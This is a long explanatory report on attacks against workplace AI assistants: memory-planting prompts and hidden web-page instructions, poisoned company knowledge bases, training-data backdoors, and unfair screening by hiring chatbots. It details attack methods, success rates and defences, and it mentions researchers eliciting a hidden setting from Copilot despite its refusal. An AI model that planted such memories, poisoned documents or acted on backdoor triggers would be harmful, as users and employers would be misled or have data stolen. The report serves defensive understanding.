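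The executive would have little reason to connect the recommendation with the blog post. Every price in the comparison could be correct, and the bias could appear only in which strengths the assistant emphasised and which supplier it put first. A colleague who asked the same question from another account might get a different recommendation, but they would notice only if they compared answers.

Microsoft's statement that this "isn't a thought experiment" is true only of the attempts to plant memories. The study did not establish how often assistants stored them, or whether doing so changed any later recommendation or purchase. Microsoft says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour in Copilot.

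*Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, overstates the findings. It treats the harm as having already happened because Microsoft tracked real attempts. It also gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

### How often planted memories work

Two later studies measured whether planted memories were stored and whether they influenced the assistant later, though neither used marketing buttons. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues added instructions to documents such as news articles and legal filings, then had six models process them. In one version, they put the instruction in a fake user review at the end of the document. In another, they used AI models to refine the instruction repeatedly after failed attempts. They then tested whether a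 stored false memory affected new conversations.

| Model | Stored from fake review | Stored from refined text | Used for a related question | Used for an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64.2% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 83% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78% | 5% |
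| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 85% | 6% |

These figures are for memories about preferences, beliefs and conversation, in systems where the model selects what to save. The last two columns cover only cases where the memory was already in the model's context.

A planted memory influences an answer only if the system stores it, retrieves it and uses it, so the overall chance is roughly the product of those three rates. GPT-5.5's memory system retrieved the false memory for 92% of related questions. For the refined text, the overall chance is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. For the fake review, it is about 2%, because GPT-5.5 rarely stored it. Gemini stored the review much more often, and its overall chance is about 47%.

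The marketers' prompts are probably no more sophisticated than the fake review. But the assistant receives them as the user's own request, which a model should be more likely to follow than a sentence in a document. A real button's success rate could therefore be well above or below these figures.

The researchers estimate that, across the whole process, false memories of this kind influenced 41% to 74% of answers to related questions but at most 1% of answers to unrelated ones. These results support Microsoft's supplier example more than the fear that a planted memory will bias every answer. Relecloud's planted memory could well affect a comparison of cloud suppliers but would be very unlikely to affect an answer about parental leave.

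Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant stored the false memory in 24 of them. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the result confirms that the live products were vulnerable but does not show how often such attacks typically succeed.

Yang and colleagues planted a single text in the material that an AI agent read during a task, then followed the agent through later tasks. With a simple planted text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once afterwards in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory software. The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, and the attacker succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks. A long-standing user's assistant may therefore be harder to influence than a new one. But the attacker still succeeded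 at least once in 45% of runs with the software that had the 5.3% rate, because each run contained many tasks.

### Whether a changed answer changes a purchase

No study appears to have followed a planted memory through to a purchase. The closest evidence is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an ebook from a catalogue, a fifth of which they had randomly marked as sponsored. When they told a chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2% took one, compared with 22.4% of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

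When the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than with the search engine. A planted memory might therefore change many decisions if it made the assistant argue for a supplier, but few if it only moved the supplier up a list.

The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a business contract. Most participants cared so little about their book that they preferred a dollar. A firm choosing a cloud provider has much more at stake, and the decision usually involves several people, whose assistants would not all have the same planted memory.

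### CoSnitch: from promotion to theft

The same technique can plant instructions that are much more harmful than a recommendation. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. A link to Copilot could normally fill in a prompt but not submit it. Varonis found a way to make the prompt run as soon as someone clicked the link, partly by asking Copilot why this was impossible. Copilot refused to help, but its explanations revealed an undocumented setting that made the attack work.

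The attacker's prompt could make Copilot search any accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. The prompt then asked Copilot to summarise a web address that contained the results, which sent them to an outside server. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email with a password in it.

The remaining flaw involved Copilot's memory. Varonis published a web page with hidden instructions, and when a user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot wrote a normal-looking one but also saved the attacker's text to its memory. In one example, the researchers used this method to tell Copilot that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The saved text would still be there after the user changed the account's password and signed in again.

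Varonis warns that a planted memory could also make Copilot forward its later answers, so that a single page visit led to continuing theft. However, the theft it describes in detail came from the link rather than from a planted memory. Rehberger had already demonstrated theft through memory in the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, as Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains. He used a document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein to plant an instruction about passwords. Whenever the user later pasted a password into a conversation, Copilot displayed it in a way that also sent it to Rehberger's server.

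Microsoft reported fixing the memory part of Rehberger's attack in December 2025 and closed the route for sending data out in March 2026. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, but Microsoft did not patch it until 18 August 2026. TechRadar lists CoSnitch as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it. A flaw in a consumer product still matters to employers if staff use their personal AI assistants for work, because the firm's administrators would not normally be able to inspect those assistants' memories.

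### Defences and their limits

Copilot lists its saved memories in its settings, where users can delete them or switch the feature off. The list helps only if users check it and recognise a planted entry. The executive might read that they prefer Relecloud and assume they once typed it. Deleting that entry may not be enough, because Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes copied planted material into new memories as they worked. Columbia Journalism Review reports research suggesting that users have less choice over what chatbots store than companies imply.

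According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft's documentation stated in April 2026 that changes to Copilot's memory produced no entries in the audit log. If a firm discovered a malicious button, its administrators could not have used that log to find out whose assistants had saved the button's instruction.

If the assistant asked for confirmation before saving a memory, users would have a chance to stop the attack. Copilot displayed only a small "Memory updated" notice after it had saved something. Rehberger argues that a chatbot should suggest a memory and wait for approval unless the user's original message clearly asked it to save one. A button's pre-filled prompt falls under that exception, because it counts as the user's message and asks the chatbot to save a memory. Requiring approval whenever a prompt came from a link would be safer.

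The approval request should also come from the application itself and show the exact text to be saved. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that turns a user's "yes" to an unrelated question into permission to save a false exemption from two-factor login checks. Even a clear request would not protect users who approve everything.

Microsoft also gives security teams a way to search emails and Teams messages for links that open AI assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". The search finds only known wording, so it is easy to evade. The consent-software firm asked assistants to tag its site as a source of expertise "for future reference". The search would match only the word "future", so the firm could evade it by deleting that phrase. The search also misses buttons that employees click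 on websites, unless their employer also checks its web traffic.

Instructions to the model have a similar weakness. Pulipaka and colleagues told models not to save memories from outside documents. Their best version of this rule cut GPT-5.5's storage rate to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% when the attack was adapted to the defence. A rule about documents may not help against buttons at all, because their text arrives in the user's own message.

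Turning memory off is more reliable, though users then have to repeat their preferences in each conversation. A firm could keep memory on for harmless matters such as writing style and turn it off for purchasing decisions. The executive could also repeat the supplier comparison with memory off, and check the saved notes if Relecloud no longer came first.

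## Poisoned company documents and training data: what experiments show

Besides an assistant's memory, an attacker can poison a company's shared documents or a model's training data. In tests of both attacks, a small amount of planted material was often enough for the attack to work. Researchers ran nearly all of these tests on laboratory systems and gave the attacker access that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

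### What a planted passage has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identified two conditions that a planted passage must meet, and much of the later work builds on them. The search must select the passage when someone asks the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the passage must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats "How much parental leave do I get?" matches the question very closely but doesn't answer it, while a convincing false policy may match the question less closely than the real policy does.

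PoisonedRAG gets around this by joining two pieces of text. The first is the target question, since nothing matches a question better than its own wording. The second is a false passage of about 30 words, which the attacker asks a language model to write. The attacker then gives a model the passage and the question, and requests a new passage if the model doesn't give the false answer. On average this took fewer than three attempts.

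In the leave example, the planted text would open with the employee's question and then give the entitlement as six weeks instead of twenty-six. A detector that looks for injected instructions would miss it because it contains no command. It would also look like an ordinary entry on an HR FAQ page.

Zou and colleagues also tested the copied question and the false passage separately, on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. The search nearly always found the copied question, but that text alone produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false passage alone produced it 69% of the time, and the two together 97%. On another set, HotpotQA, the false passage worked every time without the copied question, so an attacker may not always need both.

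### Five passages among 100,000

Suppose a firm's knowledge base has 100,000 passages, the chatbot retrieves five for each question, and an attacker adds five passages about parental leave. The planted passages make up about 0.005% of the total. If the chatbot retrieved passages at random, an employee would see a planted one about once in 4,000 questions.

The search ranks passages by their similarity to the question and passes the top five to the model. If all five planted passages score higher than the real policy, the model doesn't receive the figure of twenty-six weeks. The planted passages only have to outrank the few others on the same subject, because a page about invoices was never going to rank highly for a question about leave.

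If only one planted passage reaches the top five, the model reads it alongside four genuine ones. Zou and colleagues measured how often the false answer won as the number of planted passages in the context changed:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
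| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Even a single planted passage succeeded about half the time, so the answer does not simply follow the majority of passages. One likely reason is that genuine passages can be relevant without containing the answer. If the other four cover sick leave, notice periods and how to fill in the form, the planted passage may be the only one that gives a number of weeks.

In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each set and added five texts per question to knowledge bases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. The simulated attacker could not read the knowledge base or send questions to the chatbot. Across eight language models, the chatbot gave the answer the attacker wanted between 88% and 99% of the time.

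The researchers also asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted. Planted passages turned up for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. An administrator who tested the leave chatbot with questions about pensions would therefore probably notice nothing.

All the main test questions had short factual answers. The results therefore apply well to questions like "How many weeks do I get?" but less well to open questions, such as whether an employee should accept a redundancy offer.

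### Newer models and single documents

The original PoisonedRAG tests used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on eight other models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time. These results suggest that the weakness did not disappear as models improved over the following two years. None of the eight is a current flagship, however, so the results do not show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

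PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to guess the question in advance. Wang and colleagues' own attack addresses this limitation by also adding a hidden ending to whatever the user types, for example through a compromised browser plug-in. The ending contains the attacker's own question, which steers the search towards the planted passages. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time on average.

That figure exaggerates the danger to a workplace. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot gave the attacker's answer to the attacker's question, whatever the user had asked. An employee who asked about parental leave and received the name of a film director would know something was wrong. An attacker who can alter what employees type also already has valuable access, and could use it to read their questions.

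Other researchers have tried attacks that use only one document. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plants a single text per question, which presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this into a short story that says the old answer used to be right, describes made-up events that changed it, and cites several authorities that supposedly confirm the new answer.

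Lu and colleagues compared the methods with one document per question. ToxicRAG succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, the better version of CorruptRAG in 55% to 77%, and PoisonedRAG in 22% to 46%. The story format is a particular concern for HR departments because real policies change. A page explaining that parental leave fell from twenty-six weeks to six after a review in January would look like any other update.

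The test conditions favoured the attacker, however. For Natural Questions, the collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, plus 100 planted ones. Nearly half of the passages the chatbot retrieved were planted, including some meant for other questions. For HotpotQA, the researchers also tried larger collections, of up to 100,000 genuine passages, and the success rate varied less than CorruptRAG's. But all four models were small, and the researchers tested no defences.

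An attacker may also want to make answers useless rather than false. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used one document per question to make answers fluent but useless, and succeeded more than 79% of the time. If a chatbot poisoned this way discussed parental leave at length, mentioned that sources disagree, and never gave a figure, employees would probably blame a badly written policy.

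Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, targeted many different questions at once. They sorted up to 2,000 questions into groups of similar ones and wrote one text for each group. With 100 planted texts, they could make the chatbot refuse to answer or send users to a malicious website for more than 90% of the questions. At a firm, that website could be a fake HR login page. The attacker in this experiment had full access to the embedding model. That is realistic if the firm uses a freely available model, but much less so for a commercial assistant whose search system is secret.

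### A test on a workplace assistant

*ConfusedPilot* (2024), by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues, tested poisoned documents on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers created files for an invented company and added a document containing false business information and instructions for Copilot to rely on that document and disregard the others. Copilot repeated the false information in its answers.

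This attack combined data poisoning with indirect prompt injection, so Xu and colleagues list it among the attacks that carry instructions. A detector is more likely to catch such a document than a plain false statement. Microsoft has changed Copilot's defences repeatedly since 2024, so the result may not hold for the current version. It is still valuable because most of the other experiments used simple systems that the researchers had built themselves.

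### Defences for a knowledge base

Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences against PoisonedRAG. One was to reword the user's question before the search, which should make it match the question copied into the planted passages less closely. The attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time, which means that an attacker doesn't need to guess an employee's exact words. Another defence, removing duplicates, had no effect because the language model had worded each planted passage differently. A third, filtering out unnatural text, could not catch the planted passages without also rejecting many genuine ones.

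Retrieving more passages helped most against the attack. With 50 passages in the context instead of five, only a tenth were planted. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA, and longer contexts take more computation to process.

A more ambitious defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so that one false passage cannot influence how the model reads the rest. Its designers can prove that some answers will stay correct as long as genuine evidence outweighs the planted evidence. According to Xu and colleagues, this guarantee covered 69% to 71% of the questions in a multiple-choice test but only 31% to 38% in a test without answer options. The guarantee does not apply to the worked example above, because all five retrieved passages are false.

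In their survey, Xu and colleagues found that few researchers had tested their defences against attackers who knew how those defences worked. Many defences look for text that seems abnormal, but newer attacks use fluent text that fits in with its surroundings. They therefore recommend checking where a document came from rather than how it reads.

This is fairly easy to do for a leave chatbot. HR could keep approved policies in a separate store that only a few named people can edit, and require a second person to approve each change. The chatbot would answer questions about leave from that store alone, so pages planted elsewhere in the firm's files would never reach its context. Someone would have to keep the store current, because outdated policies will lead the chatbot to give wrong answers even without an attacker.

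If a false answer gets through, the firm has to find its source. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method that starts from a log of the exact passages behind an answer. The software hides one suspicious piece of text at a time and asks the model again. If the false answer disappears, the hidden text probably caused it. This can identify a single planted sentence in an otherwise genuine policy, so HR can remove the sentence and keep the page. But somebody must first report the bad answer, and the firm must already have been keeping the logs.

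### 250 documents in the training data

An administrator cannot undo the poisoning of training data by deleting a page, because training has already changed the model. Much of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text. Even 0.1% would be a huge amount for a large model, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

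Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

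The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

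The result is strong evidence against measuring this risk as a percentage of the training data, but the backdoor was crude. It made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, and only when the trigger phrase appeared in the conversation. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a chatbot misstate the parental leave policy or favour one supplier in ordinary conversations. The largest model tested was much smaller than leading commercial ones, and the researchers measured the gibberish during pretraining, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

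Souly and colleagues also tested two subtler behaviours. In one test, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened as the researchers continued training the model on clean text.

In the other experiment, the researchers poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. The model learned to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. This test matters more to an employer, because organisations use fine-tuning to adapt a model to their own material.

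### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset made the poisoning effective.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had produced for other users without the instruction about German. A copy trained on this mixture answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German, but none from anyone else.

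The researchers suggest an explanation based on a simple equation:

German = a × (number task) + b × (Michael)

Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Both are always 1 in the poisoned lists, so training on them determines only the sum of a and b. The researchers argue that training then links the German mostly to the number task, which has no effect when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or any tendency towards German, which pushes a towards zero. The weight therefore moves to b, and Michael's name becomes the trigger.

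A similar effect occurred with visible content. The poison was 600 examples with outdated bird names, and the clean data was examples with current names. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the share of Michael's answers that sounded like the nineteenth century from 8.1% to 71.9%.

They also used examples in which a model cheated on its tasks under an instruction that encouraged cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data. The rate under a normal instruction did not change.

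These results do not contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who always mixed their poisoned documents with a great deal of clean text. Their training data therefore probably already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The German backdoor weakened when training continued on clean data after the poisoning had stopped, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data.

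Checking datasets one at a time can miss a backdoor. Suppose a contractor supplies examples for fine-tuning an HR chatbot. The firm trains a test model on them, finds nothing wrong, and then combines them with its own clean examples. The combination could create a backdoor that the test could not have revealed. A firm should therefore test the model it plans to use, although it may still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, and clean data was not always needed to create the backdoor. With 100,000 poisoned examples, another model learned to answer in German without any clean data.

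### How realistic these attacks are in a company

In experiments, researchers add the poisoned documents themselves, but in a company, an attacker's ability to add them depends on what the chatbot searches. If it searches a wiki that all staff can edit, any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password, could plant a page. Zou and colleagues name insiders as a threat to company databases for this reason. If the chatbot searches only a document store that three people in HR maintain, the attacker needs one of their accounts or has to persuade one of them to upload the poisoned document.

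A general assistant is more exposed because it searches whatever the employee can open. A colleague may only need to share a poisoned file with the victim, and EchoLeak showed that an outsider could get text into Copilot's context by email.

The assumption that the attacker knows the question is reasonable for HR chatbots, because employees at most firms ask how much leave they have and when they get paid. An attacker also doesn't need to see the real policy, though a planted page will be less convincing if it gets the firm's terms or job grades wrong.

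An employee who plants a false leave policy gains little, and the wiki's edit history may record their name. A supplier that wants more business or a thief who wants staff to visit a fake login page has a better motive. Honest mistakes are probably a much more common source of false passages than attacks. An old draft that states six weeks can cause the same wrong answer as a forged page, so the approved store is worth having even at a firm that expects no attack.

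Poisoning a model's pretraining data requires no access to the employer. An attacker could publish 250 web pages and hope that a developer collects them and that its filters let them through. But the attacker could not choose which firms would use the model, and for the attack to work, a trigger would have to appear in those firms' conversations. An employer can do little about this except ask the vendor how it screens its training data.

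Poisoning fine-tuning data is a more direct way to attack one employer, but fewer people are able to do it. The attacker would have to be on the team that selects the training examples, work for a contractor that supplies them, or influence them through staff ratings if the chatbot learns from its users. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often gather such data and that attackers might infiltrate them, but that researchers have studied this possibility less. An employer can avoid the risk by keeping its policies in the knowledge base, where staff can inspect and correct them, rather than training a model on them. For most employers, a planted document is therefore a more realistic threat than poisoned training data.

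None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning a real company's knowledge base or fine-tuning data to manipulate its staff chatbot. But the researchers were testing what attackers could do, not looking for incidents, and a real case would be easy to miss. If someone tampered with the leave policy page and the chatbot told an employee that they had six weeks of leave, HR would probably assume the figure was a typing error and correct it. To find out whether the change was deliberate, the firm would need the page's edit history and a record of which passages the chatbot had used.

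## Hiring chatbots: improper questions and unfair screening

A hiring chatbot can treat applicants unfairly even if nobody has tampered with its documents, memory or instructions. It may ask for information that the employer shouldn't collect at that stage, or reject people under a rule that has little to do with the job. Both faults can result from a choice made in good faith during setup.

### Where improper questions come from

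The simplest source of improper questions is the script. Some hiring chatbots ask every applicant a fixed list of questions, and whoever wrote the list may have included "Do you have any health problems that could affect your attendance?" This fault is easy to find because every applicant gets the question, and HR can delete it.

A chatbot built on a language model can also ask questions that aren't in its script. Suppose the operator tells it to follow up on anything unclear in an applicant's work history. An applicant mentions leaving one job in March and starting the next in December. The chatbot asks what happened in between, the applicant says they were having cancer treatment, and the chatbot asks whether they have fully recovered. Checking the script would not reveal this problem. The employer would have to read transcripts or run tests with invented applicants, including some with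 gaps in their work history.

Even a neutral question can bring out sensitive information. The answer to "When did you leave school?" reveals an applicant's approximate age, and "Why can't you start until September?" may lead someone to mention a pregnancy. It is safer to ask only about what the job requires, such as whether the applicant can work the advertised shifts. Some applicants will still explain why they can't, so the operator also has to decide whether the person making the hiring decision should see that explanation. An operator could deliberately instruct a chatbot to extract personal details, but these disclosures can happen without such an instruction.

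US federal law restricts employers' questions about disability more tightly than questions about pregnancy or age. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer generally may not ask questions likely to elicit information about a disability before making a conditional job offer. Asking such a question can break the law even if the applicant has no disability. For pregnancy and age, federal law mainly prohibits employers from using the information against the applicant, although asking for it can be evidence that they intended to do so.

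### The chatbot that rejects employment gaps

In May 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, published guidance on such tools titled *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms*. One example is a chatbot programmed to reject anyone who mentions a significant gap in employment. An applicant who had stopped work for medical treatment could lose the job because of a disability, even if the chatbot never asked about health and the employer did not intend to exclude disabled people.

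The EEOC calls this "screen out". It is unlawful if the applicant could do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation where the law requires one. The employer can defend its rule by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem. In some jobs, people with long gaps may on average have outdated skills, and an employer might use this to defend its rule. But the employer could test the skills directly, and a gap is very weak evidence of whether someone can operate a till.

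In another of the agency's examples, a chatbot screening applicants for cashier jobs rejects everyone who cannot stand for long periods. This might exclude a wheelchair user who could do the job at a lowered cash register. The chatbot's question is about the work, but the screening doesn't allow for people who would do the work differently.

An employer may be responsible for what a chatbot does on its behalf, even if it bought the chatbot from a vendor. The EEOC advised employers to ask vendors to confirm that a tool does not ask questions likely to reveal a disability. A vendor could honestly confirm this based on the chatbot's script, but a chatbot that improvises could still ask such questions in conversation.

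### Which laws still apply

The EEOC removed this guidance from its website in early 2025, along with a 2023 document on AI and Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The law professor Pauline Kim told TechTarget that the guidance had only explained existing law. According to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), the ADA, Title VII and the federal law against age discrimination still apply to employers that use AI.

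Enforcement has changed more than the statutes have. Title VII prohibits both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without an adequate job-related reason. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* describes an internal memo showing that the EEOC planned to close its pending disparate impact cases at the end of September 2025. Applicants could still go to court themselves.

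In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race by making them liable for unequal results regardless of intent. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state claims.

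Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends disparate impact law. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Disparate impact law matters a great deal for chatbots because an applicant excluded by a rule against employment gaps will rarely find evidence that anybody intended to discriminate. The Justice Department's concern also has some force, since an employer that cared only about equal pass rates might adjust results by race, but it could instead drop the rule for everyone.

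An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in a way that results in discrimination. Cooley cites the example of a tool that excludes applicants from certain zip codes. Illinois employers therefore have to consider their chatbots' results regardless of what federal agencies enforce.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. EU equality law already covers indirect discrimination, and the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, giving online recruiting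 without human involvement as an example.

### The four-fifths test

US employers have long checked for disparate impact by dividing each group's pass rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign.

Suppose a chatbot screens 100 men and 100 women, and passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's pass rate is about 67% of the men's (0.40 ÷ 0.60), so the chatbot fails the 80% test. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher*, a result below 80% means that disparate impact "may be present".

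The calculation shows that the pass rates differ but not why. The chatbot might penalise career breaks, which more of the women had taken. Or more of the women might have lacked a licence that the job really requires, in which case the employer may be able to justify the result. To find the cause, the employer could submit pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, such as a year's break.

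The ratio also takes no account of the number of applicants or of how many the chatbot rejects:

| Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | Chance is an unlikely explanation |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Chance could easily explain the gap |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.83 | Chance is almost impossible |
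| 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.82 | The chatbot rejects women ten times as often |

If every applicant had a 50% chance of passing, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row would occur about 0.6% of the time. With ten applicants in each group, the number passing would differ by two or more about half the time. The last two rows pass the test despite large differences in treatment.

A chatbot is often only the first stage of hiring, and small disadvantages multiply across stages. If women pass the chatbot screen, a written test and an interview at 85% of the men's rate each time, each stage meets the four-fifths rule. But women's overall pass rate is about 61% of men's (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), well below the rule's 80% threshold.

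The test is particularly poor at detecting disability discrimination. An employer usually doesn't know which applicants are disabled, and disabilities differ so much that a good average result is little evidence of how any individual was treated. A chatbot could pass most disabled applicants and still unlawfully reject one who took a year off for treatment. For this reason, the EEOC warned that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" are usually referring to characteristics such as race and sex, and the tool may still screen out applicants because of a disability.

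The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC plans to rescind. National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. Employers can still use the calculation, and those facing private or state claims have good reason to do so.

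### A field experiment with 70,000 applications

The best evidence in favour of AI interviews comes from Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones. An AI voice agent called Anna was to interview 40,103 applicants, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose. (Some people applied more than once.)

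Anna began each call by disclosing that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. In every group, a human recruiter made the hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores in language and analytical tests.

| Outcome among everyone assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
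| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group received about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, a relative increase of 12%. These figures include people who refused to talk to the AI or whose call failed, so the increase doesn't come from leaving them out. If recruiters had just been more lenient when reviewing interviews they hadn't conducted, retention or productivity would probably have suffered. But among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the other group. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, also found no fall in the productivity of those hired.

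Anna's interviews were also more thorough, covering a median of nine topics compared with five for human recruiters. Human recruiters cut short about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant seemed not to meet a requirement, while Anna did so in about 7%. A longer interview could help an applicant whose first answer sounds unpromising.

In a survey afterwards, 3.30% of the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of the group with human interviewers. The difference is encouraging, but it is based on only 62 people in the AI group and 22 in the other. The percentages also don't quite match the paper's group sizes (1,818 and 346), which would give 3.4% and 6.4%. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and people who had hung up on Anna may have been less likely to respond. The question measured what applicants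 felt, so it would have missed discrimination they didn't notice.

Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. They may have done so because it was more convenient, not because they trusted it more. They could talk to it whenever they liked, even straight after the invitation, whereas a recruiter had to find time for them.

PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment with other firms, but the random assignment and large sample still make it much stronger evidence than a vendor's own claims.

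### Applicants whom the average can hide

The average result can improve even if a small group is seriously harmed. Suppose 2% of applicants have a speech impediment that the AI cannot handle, and none of them gets an offer as a result. If they would otherwise have succeeded as often as everyone else, the overall offer rate would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, a loss that the AI group's one-point advantage would easily hide.

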